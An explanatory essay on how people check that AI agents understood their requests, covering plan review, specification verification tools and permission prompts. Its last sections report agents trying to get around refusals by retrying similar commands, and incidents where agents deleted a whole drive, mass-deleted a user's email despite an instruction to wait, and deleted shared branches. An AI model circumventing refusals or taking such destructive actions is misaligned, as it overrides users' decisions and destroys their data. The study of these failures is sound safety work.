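*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft research prototype that browses the web, runs code and handles files. It uses a similar process, called co-planning. The agent first asks a question if the request seems unclear. It then shows the user an editable list of steps and starts work only after the user accepts it. The steps are in plain language because a Python program, though more flexible, would be harder for users to understand.

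Co-planning can help even when the request is clear. Suppose a user asks the agent to buy a charger for a Surface laptop, and the agent plans to look on Amazon. If the user knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger, they can correct the plan. If the agent had only restated the request, the restatement would have been accurate, but the user wouldn't have learned where the agent planned to shop.

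Mozannar and colleagues tested the agent on 162 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants. It completed 30.3% of them alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written plan for each task. But this user also helped during the work, and supplied the final answer in the 18% of tasks where the agent had none, so the improvement can't be attributed to plan review alone.

Twelve people also tried the system, and seven of them edited plans before the agent started, usually to add their own preferences. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports that ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's price, so it estimated one, and only three participants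 noticed. It also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which only two noticed. The agent made these choices while browsing, so reviewing the plan would probably not have caught them.

### Whether people catch flawed plans

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, gave 248 people plans that GPT-3.5-turbo had written for six everyday tasks, three of them flawed. They asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce the right outcome. The table shows the answers of the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene while the agent carried it out:

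| Task | Plan | Trusted the plan | Agent got the right result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 89% | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 79% | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Correct | 94% | 95% |
| Book flights | Correct | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip | Correct | 81% | 6% |

On average, participants trusted the flawed plans almost as often as the correct ones (86% and 87%). Trusting the credit card plan was reasonable, since the agent usually succeeded despite the flaw. But 89% trusted the currency plan, which failed every time. The plan put two exchanges into one step, and the agent could perform only one action per step, so it always left one out. Participants could have read the plan correctly and still missed this, because the limit was a quirk of the study's software. The trip plan was correct, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that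 didn't match the request.

Letting people edit the plans had mixed effects. When participants could edit but not intervene later, success at the currency task rose from 0% to 10%, while success at setting alarms fell from 95% to 75% because some people damaged a correct plan. Current models write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, but this may not make reviewers better at finding the flaws that remain. Air traffic controllers, for example, miss wrong read-backs partly because nearly all of them are right.

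Software professionals often skim plans too. Of the ten whom Felder and colleagues interviewed, six skimmed plans, limited their reading time or skipped them, and five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand. They often expected to check the result or knew they could undo it. One spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the resulting code line by line. Skimming the plan and checking the result makes sense when the work is easy to undo, but not when the plan includes something irreversible, such as emailing every customer.

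Careful reading also can't reveal a fact that the plan leaves out. One interviewee described a plan that relied on a connection their network didn't allow. The restriction appeared only deep in another team's documentation, so a reviewer would have had to know about it already to catch the problem.

### Making plans easier to question

Felder and colleagues built Waypoint to show reviewers where a plan relies on a guess. For each important assumption, the agent must cite a file it has read, name an outside source, link to a check it will run later, or state that the assumption has no support. The plan also lists what the agent couldn't inspect, the alternatives it rejected and the criteria for finishing each phase.

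In a study with 16 participants, most of them professional developers, each person planned one new feature with Waypoint and another with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex. With Waypoint, they made 15 requests to correct or add required behaviour, compared with 7 in the ordinary modes, and 20 requests for tests or other evidence, compared with 6. Review and revision took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes with the ordinary modes.

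Fifteen of the 16 participants said that Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do, but their scores on a short quiz didn't differ significantly. They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan. Felder and colleagues hadn't planted any flaws in the plans, so the study can't show whether this willingness was justified.

Agents then carried out all 32 plans, and every program passed the researchers' tests of the requested behaviour. All 16 programs that agents wrote without a plan also passed. The requests were unusually clear, which probably left less for a plan to correct. The tests were also incomplete, and one program passed even though the agent had left out the planned changes to the website and mobile app.

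Asking users questions may reveal more of what they want than showing them a plan. Kumar, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways*, had 24 people use a spreadsheet agent with and without a plan mode that first asked clarifying questions. In plan mode, people gave 44% of their requirements in answer to questions and only about 8% after seeing the plan. Only 10 of the 24 changed the first plan. Users of *Cocoa* (2024), another co-planning system, accepted most of the agent's proposed steps unchanged.

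The finished spreadsheets differed little between the two modes, but people using plan mode made fewer corrections afterwards. They gave 14% of their requirements after the agent had edited the spreadsheet, compared with 41% in the ordinary mode. Reducing late corrections matters more when an agent's actions are hard to reverse than when it is editing a household budget.

### When the agent departs from the plan

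Approving a good plan doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it. Felder and colleagues traced 51 requests that participants had added to their plans. Agents fulfilled 31 of 33 from the Waypoint plans but only 11 of 18 from the ordinary ones. In one case, a developer wanted to avoid changing 83 places in the code individually, so the plan called for a shared module. The agent created the module, used it in one place and edited the others separately.

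In Waypoint, the agent is instructed to record evidence for each criterion as it works, which may explain part of the difference. But the two sets of requests weren't the same, and six of the seven failures in the ordinary modes concerned tests, final checks or working in small stages.

### Written specifications

Some tools, such as GitHub's Spec Kit and the coding tool Kiro, produce a specification, then a technical plan, then a list of tasks, and the developer reviews each document before the tool generates the next. The developer can correct a misreading in the specification before it spreads to the tasks. If they miss it, the later documents may be wrong even though they are consistent with one another.

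Lahiri accepts that Spec Kit makes it easier to trace code back to requirements, but criticises its specifications as informal and impossible to check by machine. For example, a test runner can't execute the sentence "the list must contain no duplicates", and both readings of "remove duplicates" satisfy it. A language model could compare the sentence with the code, but its answer might also be wrong.

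Of the 210 criteria in Waypoint's 16 plans, 161 came with a test or command that could show whether they were met, and the other 49 needed human judgement. The agent marked all 161 as complete and attached evidence. A reviewer can inspect this evidence, but the same agent had proposed many of the criteria and was reporting on its own success.

### When a model describes its own work

A model that describes its own program may draw on the request as well as the code. If it wrongly took "inactive" to mean "hasn't logged in", it may still write "This program deletes inactive customers", which the user will agree with. It may also hide a coding mistake by describing what the program was supposed to do. A user who can't read the code can't detect either error from the description.

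Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a more structured account of an agent's finished work. For questions an agent had answered by browsing the web, they listed the assumptions it had made and the requirements the answer had to meet, and marked whether the agent had met each requirement. Twelve people judged some answers with these lists and others with only the ordinary record of the agent's steps.

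| | Ordinary record | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Judged the answer correctly | 73% | 77% |
| Average time to spot a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy was too small to mean much. People found errors faster with the lists, but were more confident when they missed one. The researchers wrote the lists by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick beside that requirement. In an earlier study by the same team, people who accepted wrong answers often said they did so because the agent's process had looked reasonable.

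In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people who reviewed an agent's work on programming tasks showed similar overconfidence. They were often highly confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, partly because they ran generic checks that couldn't reveal those defects.

### Translating the program by rule

Verifiable literate programming, or VLP, is the review system that Yuan and colleagues built after studying which bugs people could recognise from a plain-language description. It takes its name from literate programming, Donald Knuth's idea that programs should be written for people to read. VLP reduces the risk of a misleading description by generating most of the text from the code with fixed rules:

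1. **Writing.** The model writes a Python program, along with conditions that should hold before or after parts of it run.
2. **Translation.** Software breaks the program into its grammatical parts and turns each part into English by rule. Names, formulas and conditions carry over from the code.
3. **Linking.** A model splits the request into individual requirements and links each one to the lines of text that seem to carry it out.
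4. **Comparison.** The model looks for mismatches. A requirement with no matching line may be a missing step, and a line with no matching requirement may be an unwanted extra. Linked passages may still differ in a formula, a value or the order of steps.
5. **Questions.** VLP highlights each suspicious line and asks the user about it. The user can accept the suggested change, keep the line or explain what they want. VLP then changes the code and updates the text.
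6. **Automatic checks.** After the user has approved the text, a model checks that the program uses library functions properly. Another tool, CrossHair, searches for inputs that break the approved conditions. Any failure goes back to the model for repair.

Suppose the program for deleting customers contains this condition:

`if last_login is None or days_since_login > 365:`

A model summarising the program might leave out `last_login is None` as a detail, but a rule that translates every condition will include it, and what the model meant to write can't affect the translation. The user still has to notice the line and understand what it would do, so VLP highlights suspicious lines.

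The rules can't translate everything. A library function's name may mean nothing to the user, so VLP has a model describe the call in a short phrase, using the function's documentation. The rules still cover the inputs, where the result goes and when the call happens. But `list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))` consists entirely of such calls, and if the model described it as "remove duplicates from numbers", the description would bring back the original ambiguity.

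VLP has a partial safeguard for this. It looks up functions similar to the one in the program, and if several would plausibly fit the request, it asks the user which behaviour they want. Yuan and colleagues didn't separately test how faithful the text was, on the grounds that fixed rules produce most of it.

The final search for failures also has limits. CrossHair can try many more cases than a person could, but it stops at a set bound and checks only the conditions that somebody has written down.

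### How much VLP helped

Yuan and colleagues tested VLP on 1,140 general Python tasks and a set of tasks based on 30 finance papers, using GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Across the models and benchmarks, pass@1 rose from a range of 28.7% to 73.2% to a range of 65.4% to 93.5%. VLP did better overall than ClarifyGPT, which asks questions before writing the final program; TiCoder, which shows the user tests; and PInG, which lets the user edit a model's comments on its code.

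A language model played the user in these tests and could see the reference solution. It could answer only what each system asked, but it knew details that a real user might never have considered. TiCoder may also have been at a disadvantage because it chose from five candidate programs per task, compared with 100 in an evaluation by its developers.

Removing the links between the request and the text lowered GPT-5.4's score from 91.9% to 72.3% on a harder subset of the general tasks. Yuan and colleagues didn't test a free description with the same links and questions, so it isn't clear how much the rules themselves contributed. PInG relies on ordinary comments, but it also lacks VLP's questions and automatic checks.

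Eight people, four of them with little programming experience, then used all four systems with GPT-5.4. For each of eight tasks, one experienced programmer and one less experienced participant tried each system. VLP's success rate fell between the two it had achieved with simulated users, one with each model. Participants rated it highest for finding problems, understanding the code and feeling confident about using it. They also found it less laborious than TiCoder or PInG. It slowed people down on short tasks, but on the finance tasks and some of the longer general ones, it produced more correct programs than the faster systems.

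With only 16 attempts per system, a single success changes the rate by about six percentage points. The initial program was wrong in all eight tasks, so the study couldn't measure how often users would spoil a correct one, as some of He and colleagues' participants did when they edited correct plans. High confidence is also hard to interpret, because Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that it can rise even when people are wrong.

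The number of questions may be the largest obstacle to everyday use:

| | GPT-5.4 | DeepSeek V4 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Questions per general task | 8.79 | 2.87 |
| Questions per finance task | 86.07 | 11.63 |
| Questions on general tasks that led to a code change | 66.3% | 64.1% |
| Questions on finance tasks that led to a code change | 55.2% | 55.1% |

At 30 seconds each, 86 questions would take 43 minutes. A user who answered 95% correctly would still get about four wrong, and users might start approving suggestions without reading them. VLP could reduce the burden by asking first about the lines that would do the most harm if wrong, such as the condition that determines which customers to delete.

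Some failures remained even after the user gave the right answer, because the model didn't apply it properly, particularly when the correction affected several parts of the program. VLP translates the changed lines again after each repair, so a user can check whether the code now reflects their answer. For example, a user who asked the program to keep customers with no recorded login can check the new text to see whether the condition that excluded them is gone.

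## Formal specifications and whether they say what was meant

If the conditions a program must meet are written in a formal language, as in VLP's final check, software can check them without interpreting English. But most users can't read formal languages, so they may find a wrong specification harder to notice than a wrong English sentence.

### From tests to whole languages

Lahiri orders formal specifications from partial to complete. The first three examples below are for the user who wants `[1,2,3,2,4]` to become `[1,3,4]`.

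| Kind | Example | What software does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Test | `[1,2,3,2,4]` gives `[1,3,4]` | Runs the program on that input |
| Runtime assertion | `assert all(numbers.count(x) == 1 for x in result)` | Checks the condition every time the program runs |
| Logical contract | For every list, a number is in the result if and only if it occurs exactly once in the list | Tries to prove that the program meets the condition for all inputs |
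| Domain-specific language | A full description of a network message format, in a notation designed for such formats | Generates the program from the description |

Tests and runtime assertions work in any common programming language. Logical contracts need a language such as Dafny, which comes with software that tries to prove that code satisfies them. For the last kind, Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which AI agents turn the prose of internet standards into formal descriptions and a compiler then generates code that provably matches each description. The system has produced code for 20 message formats. If an agent misread a standard, however, the compiler would generate code for the wrong format.

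Partial specifications can still be useful. In one experiment that Lahiri cites, conditions written by language models caught one in eight bugs in a collection of real bugs from large Java projects.

Each kind of specification covers more inputs than the one before it, but isn't necessarily closer to what the user meant. The single test in the table would expose a program that keeps one copy of each number. But a logical contract based on the wrong reading would let Dafny prove that the program does the wrong thing for every list.

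*Evaluating LLM-driven User-Intent Formalization for Verification-Aware Languages* (Lahiri, 2024) examines specifications from a project in which GPT-4 wrote Dafny programs and their specifications. The project's researchers kept the pairs that Dafny could prove. One task was to remove every number that occurs more than once, but GPT-4's specification required the program to keep one copy of each. The program therefore passed verification but would have failed validation against the task.

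### Soundness and completeness

Lahiri proposed a way to test a specification before anyone has written the program. It needs a set of tests, each consisting of an input *i* and a correct output *o*. If φ is the specification, the two measures are:

- **Soundness.** φ is sound for these tests if it accepts every correct pair (*i*, *o*).
- **Completeness.** Software changes each correct output into several wrong ones. Completeness is the number of wrong outputs that φ rejects, divided by the number tried.

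A specification that accepts everything is therefore sound, but its completeness is 0.

Lahiri's main example is a program that finds the common elements of two lists. GPT-4 had written a specification with two conditions:

1. If a number is in the result, it is in both lists.
2. No number appears in the result twice.

For the lists `[1,2,3]` and `[2,3,4]`, the correct result is `[2,3]`. The table compares this specification with one that replaces the first condition with "A number is in the result if and only if it is in both lists".

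| Output | One-way version ("if") | Two-way version ("if and only if") |
|---|---|---|
| `[2,3]` (correct) | Accepts | Accepts |
| `[]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[2]` | Accepts | Rejects |
| `[2,5]` | Rejects | Rejects |
| Completeness | 1/3 | 3/3 |

The one-way version doesn't require the result to contain anything, so a program that always returned an empty list would meet it, and Dafny could prove that it did. Adding one character, to change `==>` to `<==>`, corrects the specification.

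Expert reviewers had labelled the one-way version "strong", the highest of their three grades. Their mistake is understandable because the correct answer satisfies both conditions. To notice the gap, a reviewer has to think of a wrong answer that also satisfies them, such as the empty list. Lahiri's software generated wrong answers automatically. For lists whose common elements were 4 and 5, the specification wrongly accepted `[4]` and `[5]`, and it received a completeness score of 0.6.

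Lahiri found at least two more "strong" specifications with gaps. One was for a program that computes the largest difference between any two numbers in a list. It required only that the result be at least as large as every difference, so for `[1,4,9]` it accepted 100 as well as the correct answer, 8.

A completeness score depends on which wrong outputs the software tries. If the wrong outputs had been `[2,5]`, `[7]` and `[2,3,9]`, the one-way version would have scored 100%. Lahiri's prototype tried up to five per test, generating them through random changes such as dropping or inserting a number. Lahiri later argued that the wrong outputs should resemble mistakes that people and models make.

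The tests can also be wrong. Some specifications failed the soundness check because people had copied the expected outputs incorrectly, and one test gave the cube of 5 as 25. Even correct tests have to distinguish between the possible readings, so someone who knows the intent still has to supply or approve a test that does, as TiCoder's users do.

*VeriEquivBench* (Zeng, Che and colleagues, 2026) checks for weak specifications without using tests. It uses Dafny to prove that the program meets the specification and that the specification allows no output except the program's. Suppose a function returns the larger of *a* and *b*, but its specification requires only that the result be at least *a*. The second proof fails because the specification also allows results that the function never returns.

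This check would catch the one-way specification for common elements. But it would also reject the two-way version, which allows `[3,2]` as well as `[2,3]`, even if the user doesn't care about the order. It can't detect a misreading that the program and the specification share, so a program and specification that both keep one copy of each number could pass.

Zeng and colleagues therefore add a second step, which translates the specification back into English for the user to confirm. In their experiments, a language model took the user's place. They also report that expert specifications can be unreliable. An earlier analysis of the collection Lahiri had examined found that 10% of the specifications were wrongly treated as correct, and Zeng and colleagues found errors or ambiguities in another 18%.

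### Translating a specification back into English

A round-trip check hides the request from the model that translates a specification back into English, so that the translation can't borrow from the request. Nada Amin built a tool of this kind, claimcheck, for a hackathon in February 2026, as fernanda wrote in *New open tool*, the newsletter that announced it. The developers' documentation, on Socket's *claimcheck* page, describes these steps:

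1. A person or an agent writes a lemma, which is a statement for Dafny to prove, and claims that it covers a particular requirement.
2. One model translates the lemma into English without seeing the requirement.
3. A second model compares the translation with the requirement.
4. The tool reports the claim as "confirmed" or "disputed".

If the requirement is "remove every number that occurs more than once" and the translation is "the result has one copy of each number", the second model should dispute the claim.

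The developers tested claimcheck on 36 pairs of requirements and lemmas from five small projects. They had deliberately made eight of the lemmas faulty, for example by weakening their guarantees or making them true by definition.

| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| Two models, with the requirement hidden from the translator | 104 of 108, over three runs (96.3%) |
| One model, told to translate first and then compare | 31 of 36 (86.1%) |
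| Claude Code, with everything visible at once | 25 of 36 (69.4%) |

A tool that confirmed every claim would have been right about 28 of the 36 pairs (77.8%), better than Claude Code did. The two-model version clearly beat that, but the test was small. If all four of its errors came from confirming faulty lemmas, it missed one in six of the faulty ones. The developers credit the improvement to hiding the requirement, but that may not be the only cause, because the three methods also differed in their models, instructions and output format.

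A larger academic study found that hiding the request made less difference. Liu, Parthasarathy and Murali (2026), in *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions*, built a system called Monty, which turns English statements about Java programs into formal assertions. It works as follows:

1. A model writes five formal versions of the statement.
2. Software runs the program on many generated inputs to see which versions hold.
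3. A model describes each version in English.
4. A model compares each description with the original, clause by clause in both directions, and gives it a score. This should reveal both omissions and additions.
5. Monty discards versions with low scores, then picks the best one that the program satisfies and the best one that it violates.
6. If there is one of each, the user decides between them by judging a concrete case.

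One statement was about inserting an element at a valid position in a list. A formal version counted a position as valid only if it was less than the length of the list, which excluded inserting an element at the end. The comparison detected the difference and scored this version 0.525, below the cut-off of 0.6.

On 96 tasks, 88.5% of GPT-5.5's first attempts were correct. When Monty used the same model, 95.6% of the assertions it returned were correct. For Claude Opus 4.8, the figures were 90.6% and 92.6%. Part of the improvement came from Monty returning nothing when the versions looked doubtful. With GPT-5.5, Monty produced a correct assertion for 87 tasks, only two more than the model's first attempts did.

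The comparison scores alone were a weak signal. Given one correct and one incorrect version, Monty's scoring method would rank the correct one higher about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was 61% for a simple round trip and 62% for a model that compared the formal version directly with the English. In this experiment, translating back helped only when the system also compared individual clauses and gave the model information about the code.

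Models also did worse when the English statement was deliberately wrong about the program. The researchers suspect that models tend to write assertions that look true of the code. That would be a serious fault in a bug-finding tool, because the tool could silently replace the user's claim with a description of what the program already does.

### Errors that survive the round trip

*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett, 2026) adds a third translation. Its system turns a rule into a logical formula, the formula into English, and the English into a second formula. Software then checks whether the two formulas are equivalent. If they aren't, a model decides which translation went wrong and tries to repair it.

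The system was tested with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 on 227 rules from Texas traffic and wildlife law. The formulas matched for 45% to 67% of the rules before any repairs, depending on the model and the area of law, and for 79% to 86% after repairs.

One of the researchers then judged the first formulas for 25 rules without knowing which had passed:

| Result of the round trip | Rules | First formula faithful | One detail wrong |
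|---|---|---|---|
| Formulas matched | 14 | 13 | 1 |
| Formulas differed | 11 | 8 | 3 |

In this small sample, a match was a fairly good sign that the first formula was right, but most mismatches were false alarms. A later translation can introduce an error even when the first formula is right.

The opposite problem matters more for confirming intent. If the first formula is wrong, accurate later translations will reproduce the mistake. Suppose the user wants to remove every number that appears more than once, but the first formula keeps one copy of each. An accurate description will include the retained copy, and the second formula will match the first. Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that both formulas can be wrong in the same way, for instance when each omits the same condition. Their check may be informative mainly because a rule that is hard to translate once is also hard to translate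 consistently.

claimcheck avoids this problem by comparing the translation with the original requirement. But the comparing model may make the same assumption as the model that wrote the lemma. If the requirement is just "remove duplicates" and the translation mentions keeping one copy, a model that usually reads the phrase that way will confirm the match. The user would see the mistake at once, so it is safer to show them the translation as well as the verdict.

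Vague wording can hide a mistake even from the user, since an empty list satisfies the translation "The result has no duplicates". Socket's *lemmascript-claimcheck* page, which documents a TypeScript version of the tool, gives an example of a specification that falls short of its description. The description says that the function "clamps" a number *x* into the range from `lo` to `hi`, so that the result never falls outside it, but the formal conditions require only that the result lie in the range.

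Clamping *x* normally means leaving it alone if it is already in the range. With a range of 0 to 10, clamping 5 should give 5, but a function that always returned 0 would meet the formal conditions. Those conditions translate accurately as "the result is between `lo` and `hi`", which matches only half of the English description. Comparing the two clause by clause is a sensible response, but whoever does it has to recognise everything that a single word such as "clamps" implies.

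A translation can also name a condition that the guarantee depends on without explaining what the condition means. In one of claimcheck's examples, the requirement is that a counter never goes below zero. The lemma guarantees this for any counter that satisfies a condition called `Inv`, but the example gives the tool the lemma without the definition of `Inv`. If no counter could satisfy `Inv`, the lemma would be true but would guarantee nothing, and its translation would look the same.

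### A formal query that the user can read

Astrogator makes the specification itself readable, so the user doesn't depend on a translation. Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, designed it for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing remote computers. The intended process is:

1. The user describes a task in English.
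2. A model turns the description into a formal query that resembles English.
3. The user reads the query and confirms or corrects it.
4. A model writes an Ansible program.
5. Software works out what the program would do and checks this against the query.
6. The user reviews any assumptions or extra actions that the query didn't settle.

One of their examples is "copy a file from /path/a to /path/b". Ansible runs on one computer, the controller, and manages others remotely. The file could therefore go from the controller to the remote computer, in the other direction, or from one place to another on the remote computer. The researchers meant the last of these, but all six models they tried copied the file from the controller. A formal query has to settle the question with something like this:

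`copy file from remote "/path/a" to remote "/path/b"`

A user can check this without knowing Ansible. The query language also avoids technical details that the user might not know. For example, it uses the name `numpy` for that Python library, and a separate database supplies the package name for each operating system.

Like Lahiri, Councilman and colleagues argue that only the user can perform the third step. They write that the need for the user's confirmation is "not a design choice but rather a property of the problem". Let *U* be the set of programs that the user would accept, and *S* the set of programs that satisfy the query. Software can test whether a program belongs to *S* but not whether it belongs to *U*, because *U* depends on what the user has in mind, and the English description has no formal meaning to test against.

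The query is sound if *S* includes everything in *U*, and complete if *S* includes nothing else. Councilman and colleagues expect a good query to be sound but incomplete, since users don't mention every detail. The user therefore has to review the program's remaining choices in the last step. Their argument establishes who has to confirm the query, but not that this person will read it correctly.

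The evaluation couldn't settle that either, because it involved no users. The researchers wrote the queries for 21 tasks themselves and had six models, most of them small, write 1,260 programs, of which only 334 were correct.

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 277 (82.9%) | 57 |
| Incorrect programs | 70 | 856 (92.4%) |

About 80% of the programs Astrogator accepted were correct, compared with 27% of all the programs. Most of the correct programs it rejected used a valid alternative that its database didn't list, such as a different address for the same code repository.

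Of the incorrect programs that Astrogator accepted, 70% came from a copying task like the one above. None of the 60 programs for that task was correct, but Astrogator accepted 49 of them. These programs typically copied the file from the controller, which would give the right result if the controller held a file with the same contents. Astrogator listed this as an assumption for the user to review. A user who confirmed the query but ignored the list could still have received the wrong file.

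Seven other mistakes came from the difference between English and a formal language that looks like English. One task was to create a file if it didn't exist, and another was to restart a computer if necessary. Some programs overwrote the file or restarted the computer in every case. Astrogator accepted them because the queries didn't forbid extra actions when the condition was false. Most people would take "if the file does not exist, create it" to mean that an existing file should stay as it is, so they could read the query carefully and approve it without realizing that it allowed the file to be overwritten. Councilman and colleagues suggest changing the formal language so that such queries forbid the extra action.

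### What people must still read in a computer-checked theorem

Mathematicians who use proof checkers have the same problem. The checker guarantees that a theorem follows from its definitions and assumptions, so nobody needs to read the proof to know it is valid. They still have to read the theorem's statement, definitions and any assumptions.

In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, Dalal describes using Claude to write the main theorems behind the cryptographic tool VEIL in Lean. VEIL relies on thirty pages of new arguments that nobody had yet peer-reviewed. Dalal concluded that the work was strong evidence that the theorems follow from their stated assumptions, but not a substitute for peer review. A reviewer can also ask whether the assumptions are reasonable and whether the theorems describe the security that users need.

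A small mistake in a definition can change a theorem. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. Suppose somebody writes this in Lean but accidentally defines "prime" as "odd". The statement is now easy to prove, because every even number *n* is the sum of 1 and *n* − 1, which are both odd. Lean would accept the proof, and the theorem would still contain the word "prime", so only someone who looked up the definition would discover that it wasn't Goldbach's conjecture.

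A formula copied from a textbook may mean something different in Lean, even though it looks the same. For example, Lean defines subtraction on the natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on) so that the result never goes below 0, which makes 2 − 3 = 0 a theorem for those numbers.

Reading the formal text is more practical in mathematics than in some other fields. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that researchers usually formalise one theorem at a time, so the theorem's author can compare the formal version with the original. The legal rules they studied used a shared vocabulary of nearly 200 formal terms, which made checking everything by hand impractical.

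The person who wrote a theorem is well placed to check whether its formal version says what was meant. UW PLSE's *Autoformalizing Double Rounding* (2026) is a post by a researcher who wrote a paper on how computers round numbers, proving each theorem by hand, and then turned to formalising it. The theorems concern number formats, which are sets of numbers that a computer can represent. If a formal definition accidentally left out negative numbers, a proof could be valid but cover less than the paper claimed. The researcher would know that negative numbers belonged there, but another reader might not.

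Authors can also test their definitions on cases they already know, much as Lahiri tests specifications. A correct definition of "prime" includes 7 and excludes 9. The mistaken definition includes both, so trying 9 would expose the error before anyone attempted a proof.

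## Approval before a consequential action

An agent that has misread a request may delete files or spend money before anyone notices, so developers often add a check just before such actions. A *permission prompt* shows the user one specific action, such as a command, and the agent can go ahead only if the user approves it.

### When agents have to ask

Coding agents mostly follow fixed rules about when to ask for approval. In Manual mode, Claude Code asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's current documentation, *Permission modes*. OpenAI's Codex works inside a sandbox, which limits what its commands can reach. By default, Codex can read and edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but it has no network access, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. It asks for approval when it needs to go beyond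 these limits.

Users can choose stricter or looser settings:

| Agent and setting | What it can do without asking the user |
|---|---|
| Claude Code, Manual | Read project files and run read-only commands |
| Claude Code, accept edits | Also edit, move and delete files in the project folder |
| Claude Code, auto | Most things that its rules or a second model approve |
| Claude Code, bypass permissions | Almost anything |
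| Codex, default | Read, edit and run commands in the project folder, without network access |
| Codex, full access | Anything |

None of these settings depends on how sure the agent is that it has understood the request. By default, Codex can save files in the project folder without asking, including a program that returns the wrong list.

A coding agent's approval prompt typically shows the command the agent wants to run. Claude Code users can also choose not to see such prompts again, and recent versions let them approve a command and switch to auto mode in one step. Someone who is tired of prompts can therefore turn off most later ones while approving a single command.

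Rules based on the type of action work less well for an agent that operates a browser, because a click may open a menu or buy a plane ticket. The *Operator System Card* describes OpenAI's first browser agent, which asked for confirmation before critical actions. Its successor models follow a written confirmation policy that lists cases that need the user's approval, such as purchases and certain messages, but the models have to recognise these cases themselves.

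OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports how much the policy helped in simulated office work. The tasks were deliberately difficult, with ambiguous instructions and files or accounts that were easy to confuse. The table shows how often each unwanted outcome occurred:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
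| Any unwanted outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Leaked data | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |

The policy made a large difference to the older model, especially for purchases. It added little for Astra, which OpenAI had trained to be careful with such actions. These figures measure outcomes, not how often the models asked or how many of their questions were unnecessary. A model that asked before every click would do very well on this test but would be too tedious to use.

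### What happens after a refusal

An agent that can't run one command will usually look for another way to do the task. When Claude Code's automatic check blocks an action, the model receives a reason, which in most sessions is just the name of the rule. The user can find the blocked action in a list and approve it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

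An agent that is refused approval may look for a way around the refusal. OpenAI tested this by starting its models from the point where an automatic reviewer had just refused an action. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying a similar command, and GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was a warning or an "access denied" error, Sol tried to get around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%, though most of these cases were low-stakes.

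An agent can't tell from a bare "no" whether the user objects to the command or to its purpose. A user who refuses to let an agent delete a folder should add "because I still need those files", or the agent may move the folder somewhere else.

### Three accidents

In November 2025, a developer asked the agent in Antigravity, Google's programming tool, to clear his project's cache, which holds temporary files. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1433*, the agent ran this command:

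`rmdir /s /q d:\`

On Windows, `rmdir /s` deletes a folder and everything in it, and `d:\` is the whole D: drive. The command worked as designed. The `/q` option turns off Windows' request for confirmation. TechRadar's *Google's Antigravity AI deleted a developer's drive and then apologized* reports that the agent was running in Turbo mode, which let it act without checking with the developer. The account comes from the developer, and Google said it was investigating.

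A prompt might have prevented this accident, since a programmer who read the command would probably have noticed that it named the whole drive.

The next accident happened even though the user had asked for confirmation. Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, used an agent called OpenClaw to manage her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026) reports that this instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her main inbox was much larger and filled the model's context window, the amount of text it can work from at once. The system then replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary, a process called compaction, and the summary left out her instruction.

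The agent began deleting Yue's email. Willison (2026) describes a screenshot in which she asks the agent what it is doing while it runs a command to delete everything older than 15 February that isn't on a list of messages to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Yue's instruction was text in a conversation, so it worked only as long as the model had it and followed it. A permission prompt is more reliable because the software around the model enforces it. Anthropic warns of the same problem in Claude Code, whose automatic check respects limits that users state in conversation, such as "don't push". The check rereads those limits from the conversation each time, so compaction can remove them. For anything that must never happen, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which is stored in the settings.

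The third accident began with an ambiguous request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked an agent to "clean up old branches", in an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. Branches are separate lines of work on a piece of software, and there may be copies on the user's computer and on a shared server. The agent searched the server for branches that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

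A permission prompt showing that the branches were on the server could have revealed the misreading, but only if the user noticed that detail, and the command looked like a reasonable way to do what they had asked. The command that wiped the D: drive was much more obviously wrong.

### What a 97% approval rate means

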